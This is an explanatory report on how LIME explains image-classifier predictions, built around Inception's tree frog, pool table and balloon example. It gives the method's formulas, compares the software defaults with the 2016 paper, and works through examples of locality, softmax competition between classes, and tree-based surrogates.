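# Explaining image and vision-language predictions with LIME: the Inception tree frog example and its extensions

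## What does it mean to explain one prediction of an image classifier?

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It hides parts of the input, records how the model's score changes, and fits a simple model to the results. For a photograph, the explanation is the few regions that most raise the score of a chosen class. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, of the University of Washington, proposed the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Their best-known illustration comes from a shorter introduction published by O'Reilly, *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*. It uses a picture for which the top prediction of Google's Inception network was tree frog, followed by pool table and balloon.

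### What the classifier returns

An image classifier takes in a picture as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its colour, and returns one number for every class it can name. The last layer of the network first computes a raw score per class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula known as softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, write it as

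p(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

where zₖ is the logit of class k and the sum runs over all the classes. Take three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Because the probabilities must sum to one, raising one class's logit lowers the probabilities of the others. If the third logit in the example rises from 0 to 2, the first class's probability drops from 0.67 to 0.42, although its own logit has not changed. A patch of the picture can therefore affect the probability of "tree frog" by raising another class's logit, even if it has no effect on the tree frog logit. Anyone who explains a prediction must choose one of these numbers as the target score, the number to be explained.

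In practice, people read the top few classes. Ribeiro and colleagues ran Inception on a photograph containing an acoustic guitar and got electric guitar at 0.32, acoustic guitar at 0.24 and Labrador at 0.21. The other 997 classes share the remaining 0.23. The top answer is wrong but not absurd. "Why electric guitar?" and "Why Labrador?" are different questions about the same picture, and LIME explains each class separately, with its own target score and highlighted regions.

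### Inception and its thousand classes

Inception is a family of convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across a picture in successive layers. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the first of them. Its building block runs filters of three sizes and a step that pools neighbouring values side by side, then joins their outputs so the next layer receives both fine and coarse detail. GoogLeNet, the version the team entered in that year's ImageNet challenge, has 22 layers with learned parameters and takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels.

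GoogLeNet won the classification contest with a top-5 error of 6.67%, meaning that the true label was not among the five highest-scoring classes for 6.67% of the test images. This result came from averaging the probabilities of seven networks over 144 crops of each image. One network with one crop had an error of 10.07% on the validation images. This setup is closer to a LIME example, where one network scores one image.

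The challenge also fixed the labels the network can give a picture. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a collection of photographs from Flickr and other search engines, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. The categories come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and the organisers chose them so that no category contains another. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* lists 1,281,167 training images for the 2012 edition. In its list of classes, numbered from zero, tree frog is class 31, between bullfrog and tailed frog, and balloon is class 417.

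One label is a crude summary of most photographs. A runner-up class may name a second object in the picture, as "Labrador" might, or something absent that resembles what is there, as "electric guitar" does. The probabilities alone do not distinguish the two cases. The classifier also has no class for "none of these", so it assigns probabilities to the listed classes and ranks one first even when the picture shows something outside the list.

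For the network in their 2016 experiments, Ribeiro and his co-authors cite the paper on the first version of Inception, but the article with the tree frog doesn't give a version number. Later studies and tutorials mostly use Inception V3, including Garreau and Mardaoui's *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (2021), which explains V3's score for "lion", and Salesforce's tutorial *LIME for image classification*. V3 was the best network in the 2015 paper. It takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels and cut the single-crop top-1 error (the share of pictures whose highest-scoring class is wrong) from GoogLeNet's 29% to 21.2%. An explanation applies only to the network that produced the scores, so running the frog picture through V3 may give different probabilities and regions from those published in 2016.

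### The problem of trust

Ribeiro and his co-authors started from a concern about machine learning in general, rather than vision in particular, that people choose and deploy models based on accuracy figures that can mislead. Accuracy is usually measured on examples held back from training, so if the whole dataset shares a quirk, the test examples have it too. They cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the diagnosis. A model could score well by relying on the ID number, and neither the accuracy figure nor the raw records would reveal this, but a list of the inputs behind a prediction would include the patient ID.

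"Why Should I Trust You?" describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. It was right on 94.0% of held-out posts but only 57.3% of web pages on the same two subjects, where guessing would give about 50%. Much of its success on the posts had come from words in the message headers.

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish two decisions that this kind of failure undermines: whether to act on an individual prediction, as a doctor must decide with a suggested diagnosis, and whether to use a model at all. LIME addresses the individual prediction. They use "explaining" a prediction to mean showing a person something, such as a few words or patches of an image, that conveys how parts of the input relate to the output. This narrow definition leaves out why training produced this network rather than another and the steps by which the network computed its score.

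Ribeiro's April 2016 blog post, *LIME*, explains that the method's name lists the properties wanted in such an explanation. "Interpretable" means that a human can make sense of the explanation, which also limits its length. "Local" means that it should reflect how the model behaves around the one input being explained. A network with millions of parameters may be far too irregular for any short description to fit everywhere, but it may still behave simply enough near one photograph to be described briefly.

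Local findings do not carry over to other predictions. A feature that matters across the whole range of inputs may be unimportant for this one, and vice versa. If green skin raises the tree frog score in one photograph, that is no evidence that it will in the next. For a view of the whole model, the same paper adds a procedure that picks a small, varied set of predictions and shows the explanation of each. This works for text because the same words recur across documents. The paper leaves the image version to future work, since a patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another, and matching them would require some measure such as a colour histogram.

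### Probing from outside

LIME is a post-hoc method, meaning it explains an existing model without changing it. The alternative is to build a model that people can read directly, such as a shallow decision tree or a formula with five or ten terms. That works well for some medical scores, but nobody has a ten-term formula that recognises a tree frog from the pixels of a photograph.

Many post-hoc methods use the network's internals. Some compute the gradient of a score, which measures how fast the score changes when each pixel changes slightly. This normally requires access to the network's weights. Other methods display attention weights, so they work only for architectures that use such weights to combine information from different positions in the input.

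The "model-agnostic" in LIME's name means that the method needs only to submit inputs to a model and collect its scores. The same code therefore works for a neural network, a random forest or a model available only through an online service. It also works for architectures developed after the code was written.

Another reason Ribeiro and colleagues give for avoiding gradients is that they are hard to interpret when the model is confident. Under softmax, the derivative of a class's probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p). This falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the gradient nearly vanishes at high confidence. Taking the gradient of the logit instead avoids this problem, but it still describes only the effect of tiny changes to the picture, and hiding the frog's face is a large change. The score may be flat under small changes and still drop sharply when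 the face is hidden.

LIME uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so each explanation takes many queries. These queries are pictures with pieces missing, which seldom resemble the training photographs. LIME can show which parts of the input affect the score, but not how the network computes it. Two networks that return the same score for every possible picture would therefore get the same explanation, apart from chance variation.

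### Why patches and not pixels

Hiding parts of a picture requires deciding what counts as a part. Single pixels are a poor choice, even though they are what the network receives. A 224 by 224 picture has 50,176 of them, and hiding one barely changes the score, because its neighbours have almost the same colour and the object stays fully visible. A linear model with a separate weight for every pixel would need more than 50,000 scored pictures to determine those weights. The result would also be unreadable. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no user can be expected to follow an explanation with hundreds or thousands of contributing features, even if each can be inspected.

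LIME uses superpixels instead. A superpixel is a patch of neighbouring pixels of similar colour or brightness, and a picture's superpixels cover it without overlapping. In one illustration, Garreau and Mardaoui divide a photograph into 72 of them. At Inception V3's input size, each patch would have about 1,240 pixels, so removing one would visibly change the picture, and 72 numbers, one per patch, are few enough to estimate and rank. Superpixel borders also tend to follow edges in the picture, unlike the borders in a plain grid of squares, so a patch is more likely to fall on the frog or on the background than across both.

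Only the explanation uses superpixels. The network still receives a full grid of pixels each time, some with replacement colours, and no part of the network has to correspond to a superpixel. For the same reason, LIME can explain a text model word by word even when the model works with long vectors of numbers that a reader can't interpret.

The choice of unit also affects what an explanation can express. Pixels of similar colour don't always belong to the same meaningful part of an image, so one patch may merge an eye with the skin around it, and another may cover half of an object that matters only as a whole. Some properties also have no particular location. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole image, so a list of present and absent patches cannot show that the prediction depends on it.

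### Models that take images and words

Inception is now a historical network. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) audits how researchers use a popular gradient-based method. The 2025 and 2026 papers it lists deal with vision transformers (networks that cut a picture into square patches and relate them through attention), hybrids of these and convolutional networks, and vision-language models. LIME needs only a score, so it applies to all of these as it did to Inception. Medical researchers also use LIME. *Medical Imaging Fusing Vision Transformer* (2026), on screening for cancer of the larynx, cites a 2025 study by R. K. Gupta that uses it in the diagnosis of skin cancer.

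A vision-language model takes an image and a text and returns a score, an answer or free text. Given a photograph and the caption "a frog holding a heart", it might return a number for how well they match. Given the photograph and a question, it might return a sentence. Image and text are two modalities, or kinds of input. With such a model, LIME can hide words as well as superpixels. When the output is a sentence, someone has to define a single number for LIME to explain.

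The phrase "multimodal explanation" can refer to the form of the explanation or to the model's input. In the first sense, a highlighted picture with a written sentence is multimodal even if the model is Inception, which takes only images. This report uses the second sense, in which an explanation is multimodal if it accounts for a prediction based on several kinds of input. Such an explanation can be just a list of numbers, for example one for the image patch with the frog's face and another for the word "frog" in the question.

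## How does LIME compute which image regions to highlight?

LIME has the network score many copies of the photograph, each with random superpixels hidden. It then fits a linear model, called the surrogate, to those scores. The model's coefficients estimate how much each superpixel contributed to the scores, and LIME highlights the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

### Making and scoring the masked pictures

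LIME first segments the image. Ribeiro and colleagues allow any standard algorithm for this, and the software Ribeiro released uses quickshift by default. As Garreau and Mardaoui describe it, quickshift treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for its colour and two for its position, so neighbouring pixels of similar colour lie close together. The algorithm links each pixel to a close neighbour in a more crowded part of this five-dimensional space, then cuts any link that is too long. Pixels that remain linked form one superpixel. The user can set the maximum link length but not the number of superpixels, which varies from image to image. Garreau and Mardaoui work with roughly 100 superpixels.

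LIME then draws a random sample of masks. For a picture with d superpixels, a mask is a list of d ones and zeros, where 1 means LIME keeps the superpixel and 0 means LIME hides it. The original picture's mask is all ones. With 60 superpixels there are 2⁶⁰ possible masks, more than a billion billion, which is too many for LIME to try them all.

LIME's random masks hide many superpixels together, so if a photograph shows two tree frogs, some masks remove both. Hiding one superpixel at a time and noting how far the score drops would be simpler and take only 60 queries, but the score may barely move when only one frog disappears, so neither would appear to matter. Ribeiro and colleagues saw a similar problem with a method that removed words one by one from product reviews. It did poorly on decision trees because changing a single word often had no effect on the prediction.

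A hidden superpixel still needs some colour, so LIME prepares a second version of the picture, made entirely of fill, and combines the two. For a pixel u in superpixel j, the new colour is

new(u) = zⱼ · original(u) + (1 − zⱼ) · fill(u)

where zⱼ is the mask's entry for that superpixel. If zⱼ is 1, the pixel keeps its original colour, and if zⱼ is 0, it takes the fill. Ribeiro and colleagues used grey in 2016. The software's default is the average colour of the superpixel itself, so a frog's eye turns into a flat patch of some brownish green. The choice of fill can change the explanation.

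The network scores each masked picture as it would any other photograph, and LIME records the target score, normally the probability of the class being explained. LIME now has a table with one row per masked picture, containing the mask and the score. With 60 superpixels and 1,000 masks, the table has 1,000 rows, each with 60 ones and zeros followed by a probability.

LIME can use the same masked pictures to explain several classes, such as tree frog, pool table and balloon, because the network returns probabilities for all of them each time it is queried. By default, the software fits a separate surrogate to the probabilities for each of the five classes that rank highest on the original picture.

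### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of a picture x as the solution of a general problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

In this formula:

- f is the model being explained, reduced to a single target score.
- g is a candidate surrogate, which takes a mask and returns an estimate of the score.
- G is the family of surrogates allowed, such as all linear models.
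- πₓ gives each masked picture its proximity weight, which is larger the closer that picture is to x.
- L measures unfaithfulness, meaning how badly g reproduces the scores of f near x.
- Ω measures how complicated g is.

"Argmin" means the g that makes the sum in brackets smallest, and ξ(x) is that surrogate. The two terms trade off against each other. A surrogate with a coefficient for each of 100 superpixels can match the network's scores more closely than one with ten coefficients, but it is harder to read.

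The formula leaves room for surrogates of other kinds. G could contain decision trees, for example, with Ω as the depth of the tree. Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models, which add up one coefficient for every superpixel that the mask keeps:

g(z′) = w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + … + w_d z′_d

Here z′ is the mask, z′ⱼ is its entry for superpixel j, and wⱼ is that superpixel's coefficient. The software also adds an intercept, which is the surrogate's estimate for an image with every superpixel hidden.

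For unfaithfulness they use a weighted sum of squared errors:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · [ f(z) − g(z′) ]²

The sum runs over all the masked pictures, where z is the picture and z′ is its mask. The term in brackets is the difference between the network's score and the surrogate's estimate. Squaring it means that overestimates and underestimates count equally, and that one large error counts more than several small ones with the same total. The proximity weight then scales the squared error, so errors count less on pictures that have little in common with the original.

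The weight comes from an exponential kernel, a function that falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as distance grows:

πₓ(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

D measures the distance between the original and the masked picture, and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. The weight is 1 at distance zero, 0.37 at a distance of σ, and 0.02 at 2σ.

Ribeiro and colleagues set a hard limit on complexity. Ω is zero if at most K coefficients are nonzero and infinite otherwise, which rules out any longer explanation. This makes the problem hard to solve exactly because there are so many possible sets of K superpixels. For example, there are about 75 billion ways to choose 10 superpixels out of 60.

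LIME therefore uses a shortcut called K-Lasso. The Lasso is a form of regression that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Under a heavy penalty, all the coefficients are zero. As the penalty decreases, the most useful superpixels get nonzero coefficients first, and the procedure stops when K superpixels have them. The penalty also makes these coefficients too small, so LIME keeps only the selection and refits the K chosen superpixels by least squares without a penalty.

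### The 2016 paper and the software

Most published image explanations come from the software, which differs from the paper at nearly every step.

| Step | Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) | Software defaults, as Garreau and Mardaoui describe them |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | any standard algorithm | quickshift |
| Drawing a mask | pick the number of superpixels to keep at random, all numbers equally likely, then pick which ones | toss a fair coin for each superpixel |
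| Fill | grey | the superpixel's mean colour |
| Distance | Euclidean, for images | cosine, between masks |
| Kernel | exp(−D²/σ²) | exp(−D²/2ν²), with ν = 0.25 |
| Fit | Lasso selects K superpixels, then least squares | ridge regression on all superpixels |
| Number of masks | depends on the experiment | 1,000 |
| Shown to the user | positive superpixels, with K = 10 | usually the top five positive superpixels |

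The current reference pages for the LIME package list the same kernel width, distance, number of masks and number of displayed superpixels as the right-hand column, and the current code still matches the rest of that column. The code draws every mask by coin tosses except the first, which it always sets to all ones so that the sample includes the original picture.

The two kernels have the same shape. A width of 0.25 in the software corresponds to σ = 0.35 in the paper's formula. The distances differ more. Ribeiro and colleagues define D between the original picture and its altered copy, so with Euclidean distance a large or strongly coloured superpixel moves the copy further away when it disappears. The software compares masks instead of pictures. If s of the d superpixels are hidden, the cosine distance from the mask of all ones works out as

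D = 1 − √((d − s) / d)

Garreau and Mardaoui point out that the proximity weight depends only on how many superpixels are hidden. A mask that hides only the frog's face has the same weight as one that hides only a small piece of sky, if each region is one superpixel.

Ridge regression, the software's method of fitting, minimises the weighted squared errors plus a penalty:

Σ πᵢ · (yᵢ − β·zᵢ)² + λ‖β‖²

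Here yᵢ is the network's score for masked picture i, zᵢ its mask, πᵢ its proximity weight and β the list of coefficients. ‖β‖² is the sum of their squares, and λ, set to 1 by default, controls the strength of the penalty. Ridge regression shrinks coefficients towards zero but, unlike the Lasso, doesn't set any exactly to zero. With 1,000 masks the shrinkage is slight, roughly one percent for a picture with 60 superpixels, and Garreau and Mardaoui leave the penalty out of most of their analysis.

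By default, the software gives every superpixel a coefficient and shortens the list only for display, whereas in the paper K limits the surrogate itself. The package still offers the Lasso as an option. If a user asks for six superpixels or fewer at the fitting stage, the software uses a different procedure, which starts with none and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the fit. Two people who both report "LIME with five regions" may therefore have used different surrogates, one fitted to all the superpixels and trimmed afterwards, the other fitted to only five.

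Explaining one Inception prediction took Ribeiro and colleagues around 10 minutes, while explaining a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 masked inputs took under 3 seconds on a laptop. Almost all of LIME's running time goes to querying the model, so it depends on how quickly the model scores a picture and on the number of masks. The size of the model's training dataset doesn't affect it.

### From coefficients to a highlighted picture

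In the last step, the software sorts the superpixels by coefficient, drops the negative ones and marks the first five that remain. The user can also have the negative superpixels, which lower the class's score, marked in another colour. Ribeiro and colleagues showed only the positive superpixels for electric guitar, acoustic guitar and Labrador and greyed out the rest of the photograph, because positive superpixels suggest why the network might predict a class.

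This display doesn't show the coefficients, so a superpixel that raises the probability by 0.65 looks the same as one that raises it by 0.05. The default threshold is zero, so any superpixel with a positive coefficient is highlighted if it is among the top five. The display also doesn't show how well the surrogate fits, which the software calculates as a weighted R². This is 1 if the surrogate reproduces every score exactly and 0 if it does no better than a constant. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend reporting an estimate of the fit to the user, because a network may behave too irregularly near an image for any linear model to describe it.

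### A worked example with three regions

An invented network makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose a picture has only three superpixels, the frog's face (F), its hands (H) and the background (B), and the probability of tree frog is

P(tree frog) = 0.05 + 0.50F + 0.10H + 0.05B + 0.20FH

Each letter is 1 if LIME keeps the region and 0 if the region is hidden. The last term is an interaction, which adds 0.20 to the score only if the face and hands are both visible. LIME doesn't have access to this formula and works only from the scores.

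Three regions allow eight masks, so the table lists them all. The weights are calculated with the software's formula, using a width of 0.25. The last two columns show the estimates from two surrogates, one fitted with equal weights and one with proximity weights.

| F | H | B | P(tree frog) | Proximity weight | Estimate, equal weights | Estimate, proximity weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
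| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0003 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

With equal weights, each coefficient is the difference between two averages. The four pictures that keep the face have a mean probability of 0.725, and the four that hide it have a mean of 0.125, so the face's coefficient is 0.60. The same calculation gives 0.20 for the hands and 0.05 for the background, and the intercept is 0. The surrogate has no term for the interaction, so it splits the interaction's 0.20 equally between the face and the hands, adding 0.10 to each one's own effect.

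The surrogate is then wrong by exactly 0.05 on every row. A second network whose probability was 0.60F + 0.20H + 0.05B would get the same three coefficients and the same highlighted picture, even though in that network the hands would add 0.20 whether or not the face was visible.

With proximity weights, the original picture counts most, pictures with one missing region count about three quarters as much, and the empty picture hardly counts. The fit now gives 0.65 for the face, 0.25 for the hands and 0.05 for the background, with an intercept of −0.08. Its estimates improve for every picture that includes the face or the hands, and get worse for the empty picture and the one with only the background. The estimate for the empty picture is −0.08, which is impossible for a probability, because a linear model doesn't keep its estimates between 0 and 1.

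The coefficients are larger because the proximity weights favour nearly complete pictures. As the table shows, hiding the face in the complete picture lowers the model's output by 0.70, because the interaction between the face and the hands is lost too. When the hands are already hidden, hiding the face lowers the output by only 0.50. The weights therefore move the face's coefficient from 0.60 towards 0.70. If only the original picture and the three pictures with one missing region counted, the coefficients would be exactly 0.70, 0.30 and 0.05.

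The introduction to the LIME package suggests subtracting a feature's coefficient from the predicted probability to estimate the prediction without that feature. In its example, a text classifier gives a post a probability of 0.58 for atheism, and the words "Host" and "NNTP" have coefficients of 0.14 and 0.11. Removing both words should lower the probability to about 0.33, although the page gives 0.31. In the frog example, the rule works fairly well for one region. Hiding the face should leave 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25, and the true value is 0.20. For the face and hands together, the rule predicts a probability just below zero, while the true value is 0.10, because the subtraction counts most of the interaction between the two regions twice.

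Both surrogates have an R² of about 0.98, which could easily be mistaken for a sign that they describe the network completely. In the formula, however, the hands are worth three times as much when the face is visible as when it is hidden. The main differences between the eight scores come from the face, so a surrogate that captures the face correctly will have a high R² even if it misrepresents the rest.

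These fits use ordinary least squares. Ridge regression on only eight rows would shrink the face's equal-weight coefficient from 0.60 to 0.40. But the software would draw 1,000 masks, so each of the eight possible masks would appear about 125 times and the ridge penalty would have little effect. The default display highlights up to five regions with positive coefficients, so it would highlight all three regions here. These cover the whole photograph, so the background would be marked as clearly as the face.

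### How local is "local"?

In the three-region example, one of the eight masks leaves the picture unchanged and three hide only one region. Real pictures have many more superpixels, so tossing a fair coin for each one almost never produces a mask close to the original. With 60 superpixels, a mask nearly always hides about 30.

| Hidden out of 60 | Proximity weight | Chance that a mask hides this many or fewer |
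|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | about 1 in 12 million |
| 15 | 0.87 | about 1 in 15,000 |
| 20 | 0.76 | about 1 in 150 |
| 30 | 0.50 | slightly over 1 in 2 |

A run of 1,000 masks will therefore include the original picture, which the software adds automatically, but probably no other image with fewer than 16 superpixels hidden. About 63% of the masks hide between 27 and 33 superpixels and have weights between 0.42 and 0.59. About 97% have weights between 0.29 and 0.72. The kernel formula can give weights from almost 0 to 1, but most of the masks that would get weights near either extreme are never sampled.

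As a result, the proximity weights have little effect. Suppose the face, hands and one background patch are three of 60 superpixels, the network follows the same formula as before, and the other 57 superpixels have no effect. With enough masks, the software's default weights would give coefficients of about 0.60, 0.20 and 0.05, the same to two decimals as equal weights. The face's coefficient is about 0.60 because the face adds 0.70 when the hands are visible and 0.50 when they are not, and the hands are visible in about 51% of the weighted sample.

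A coefficient from the software roughly estimates the average amount a superpixel adds to the score in pictures that have lost about half of their superpixels. Someone looking at the highlighted frog might instead want to know how far the probability would fall if only the hands were removed from the photograph. In the example, it would fall by 0.30, compared with the coefficient of 0.20. The gap could be larger for a network that behaves differently on a nearly complete photograph than on one full of flat patches.

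Narrowing the kernel would give relatively more weight to masks that keep more of the image, but it would not add more of them to the sample. With a width of 0.1, a mask that keeps 38 of the 60 superpixels would count about nine times as much as one that keeps 30. Only about 26 masks in 1,000 keep at least 38, so the fit would depend heavily on a small part of the sample and become more sensitive to chance. Garreau and Mardaoui's guarantee also requires many more masks as the width shrinks.

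Changing how LIME draws the masks has a more direct effect. The procedure in the 2016 paper makes every number of kept superpixels equally likely, so with 60 superpixels, about 18% of the masks would keep 50 or more. The sample then includes many nearly complete images and many nearly empty ones, and their distances from the original differ enough for the kernel to weight them differently. The word "local" in LIME's name describes this procedure better than the coin tosses used in the software.

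Other packages use different settings. DIANNA's *lime_image*, a wrapper around the same LIME code, has a default kernel width of 25 and draws 5,000 masks. The cosine distance between a mask and the original is at most 1, so at this width even a completely hidden picture has a weight of 0.999 and the fit is effectively unweighted. Xplique, which has its own version of LIME, by default uses 150 masks, Euclidean distance, a width of 45 and a ridge penalty of 2. For a picture with 60 superpixels, 150 masks give fewer than three scored pictures per coefficient, compared with almost 17 in the original software.

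## Why did Inception give one picture the classes tree frog, pool table and balloon?

The picture shows a frog and a red heart against a green background. LIME highlighted the frog's face for tree frog, its hands and eyes for pool table, and the heart for balloon. The O'Reilly article suggests that the hands and eyes look like billiard balls, especially on green, and that the heart looks like a red balloon. On this reading, both runner-up classes are understandable mistakes, though the picture contains neither a pool table nor a balloon.

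### What LIME measured and what its authors inferred

LIME's result for pool table shows only that Inception tended to give that class a higher probability when the frog's hands and eyes were visible. The calculation doesn't involve billiard balls. LIME's authors made the comparison to billiard balls themselves, after looking at the highlighted patches and thinking about what a pool table looks like.

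Their reading is plausible, but others also fit the highlights. Photographs of pool tables may well include players, so the network could have learned to associate fingers on a green surface with the pool table class. It could also respond to any small bright patch on green, whatever its shape. LIME can't distinguish between these possibilities because it only hides or keeps regions, without changing their shape or colour.

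The remark about the green background adds the claim that the hands matter more on green than on another colour. A linear surrogate can't represent this kind of interaction.

The article reports no test of the resemblance. The following experiments are proposals, and each would use the logit of the class in question as the target score:

- Recolour the background, keeping its brightness the same. If green matters, pool table's logit should fall.
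- Replace the hands with oranges or coins of the same size, then with squares of the same colour. If roundness matters, the round objects should preserve more of the logit than the squares.
- Check Inception's other ball classes, such as tennis ball and croquet ball. If the hands look like balls to the network, hiding them should lower those logits too.
- Replace the heart with a red disc, then with a blue heart, to separate the effect of colour on balloon from the effect of shape.

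Testing the claim about hands on green takes four pictures, with and without the hands, on green and on grey. If z is pool table's logit, the interaction is

z(hands, green) − z(no hands, green) − z(hands, grey) + z(no hands, grey)

A value of zero means the hands add the same amount on either background, and a positive value means they add more on green. Even a clear result would apply only to this frog, so the experiment would have to be repeated on other pictures of hands on green to show that the network responds this way in general.

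### The guitar that Inception called electric

In the 2016 research paper, Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the method with a different picture, of an acoustic guitar that Inception labelled electric. They attribute the mistake to the fretboard, which LIME highlighted when explaining the electric guitar label. They argue that this explanation should increase trust in the classifier despite the error, because it shows that the network is not behaving unreasonably.

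The fretboard is a better explanation for why the network predicted a guitar than for why it scored electric guitar above acoustic guitar. Acoustic guitars have fretboards too, so the same region might raise both scores. Explaining the ranking would require comparing the fretboard's effect on each score, but the paper only shows the highlighted regions for each class separately.

The preference was also slight. Under softmax, the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

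z_a − z_b = log(p_a / p_b)

For the two guitars, this gives log(0.32 / 0.24) = 0.29. Any region that adds 0.3 more to the electric guitar logit than to the acoustic guitar logit would be enough to put electric guitar ahead.

### Classes compete for probability

Softmax makes the class probabilities sum to one, so a region of the picture can change one class's probability by changing another class's logit. Suppose a network with only three classes gives the complete frog picture a logit of 4 for tree frog and logits of 2 and 1.6 for the other two classes. If hiding the face lowers the tree frog logit to 2 and leaves the others unchanged, the probabilities of the other two classes more than triple.

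| | Tree frog | Pool table | Balloon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, complete picture | 4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Logit, face hidden | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Probability, complete picture | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Probability, face hidden | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Effect of keeping the face on the logit | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of keeping the face on the probability | +0.44 | −0.26 | −0.18 |

In this example, removing the face more than triples the probability of pool table but leaves its logit unchanged. An explanation of the probability would therefore give the face a negative coefficient for pool table. A reader might wrongly conclude that the network treats a frog's face as evidence against pool tables.

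The effects on the three probabilities add up to zero. In the software's default fit, each superpixel's coefficients also add up to zero across all thousand classes, because the probabilities sum to one whichever superpixels are masked. If a region has a positive coefficient for tree frog, its coefficients for the other classes must therefore add up to an equal negative amount.

Competition between classes can also hide evidence for a class. Suppose the hands add 1 to the tree frog logit and 0.5 to the pool table logit. Hiding them leaves logits of 3, 1.5 and 1.6, and pool table's probability rises from 0.11 to 0.15. The hands would get a negative coefficient for pool table even though they raise its logit. Keeping a region raises a class's probability only if the region raises that class's logit by more than it raises log Σ exp(zᵢ). When one class dominates, log Σ exp(zᵢ) is close to that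 class's logit.

In the real frog picture, then, the hands raised pool table's logit relative to those of other classes. They may have done so by raising pool table's logit or by lowering tree frog's. In the invented network, if hiding the hands raised the tree frog logit from 4 to 4.5, pool table's probability would fall from 0.11 to 0.07, and LIME would highlight the hands for pool table even though pool table's logit hadn't changed.

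The balloon explanation gives some evidence against that second possibility. If only the tree frog logit changed, the probabilities of all other classes would be multiplied by the same factor, so LIME would favour the same regions for pool table and balloon. But the article describes the hands and eyes for pool table and the heart for balloon. Unless this difference is due to chance in the masks, at least one of the two logits must have responded directly to something in the picture.

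In *LIMETREE*, Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach (2025) describe a real case of competition. They divided a photograph of a dog and a tennis ball into eight segments. The network's top three classes for the photograph were tennis ball (99.28%), golden retriever (0.67%) and Labrador retriever (0.04%). LIME gave the segment with the ball a large negative coefficient for both breeds. When they hid that segment, the probability of golden retriever rose to 97%.

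Competition between classes could account for nearly all of this jump, so the ball need not have been evidence against dogs. In the original picture, all the classes except tennis ball had a combined probability of 0.72%, and golden retriever alone had 0.67%. If hiding the ball had removed the tennis ball class entirely and left every other logit unchanged, golden retriever would have reached 0.67 / 0.72, or about 93%.

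### Explaining logits instead

The invented example is easy to read with logits as the target score, because the face gets +2 for tree frog and zero for the other two classes. Logits also have no upper or lower limit, so a linear surrogate can't produce an impossible estimate, whereas its estimate of a probability can fall below 0 or above 1.

Logits can mislead too, because adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. A region that raised all thousand logits by 1 would get a positive coefficient for every class without affecting the prediction. A class's logit can also rise a lot while its probability barely changes. A rise from −10 to −5 is larger than the change the face makes in the example, but if the tree frog logit were 4, the class's probability would still be near zero.

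The difference between two logits avoids the first of these problems, because an equal increase in both logits cancels out. It also suits more specific questions, such as "Why electric guitar rather than acoustic guitar?" The log-ratio formula gives the difference even when an online service returns only probabilities, provided they have enough decimal places for both classes. With the default linear fit, the coefficients for the difference are those for one logit minus those for the other.

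The best target score depends on the question. Finding out what would change the network's answer requires the probabilities, because they reflect competition between classes. The pool table logit is a better starting point for testing whether Inception responds to hands as it does to billiard balls, since the pool table probability also depends on the tree frog score.

### Trees in place of linear surrogates

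A regression tree can express interactions between superpixels, which a linear surrogate can't do even with a different target score. The tree groups the masks by whether one superpixel is visible, then divides each group by another superpixel, and so on. The estimate for each final group, called a leaf, is the average score of its masked pictures.

The earlier example with three regions shows the benefit. In that network the hands add 0.30 to the tree frog probability when the face is visible and 0.10 when it is not, but the equally weighted linear surrogate gave them 0.20 throughout. A tree that splits on the face and then on the hands has four leaves:

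| | Hands visible | Hands hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Face visible | 0.875 | 0.575 |
| Face hidden | 0.175 | 0.075 |

The table shows both effects of the hands directly. The tree leaves out the background, which adds 0.05, and each of its estimates is off by 0.025, half the error of the linear surrogate.

In *Explaining the Predictions of Any Image Classifier via Decision Trees*, Shi, Zhang and Fan (2019) applied this idea to Inception and called the method Tree-LIME. It keeps LIME's masks and proximity weights but replaces the linear model with a regression tree. The algorithm starts with a one-level tree and adds levels until its estimate for the original picture is close enough to the network's probability or the tree reaches a set depth.

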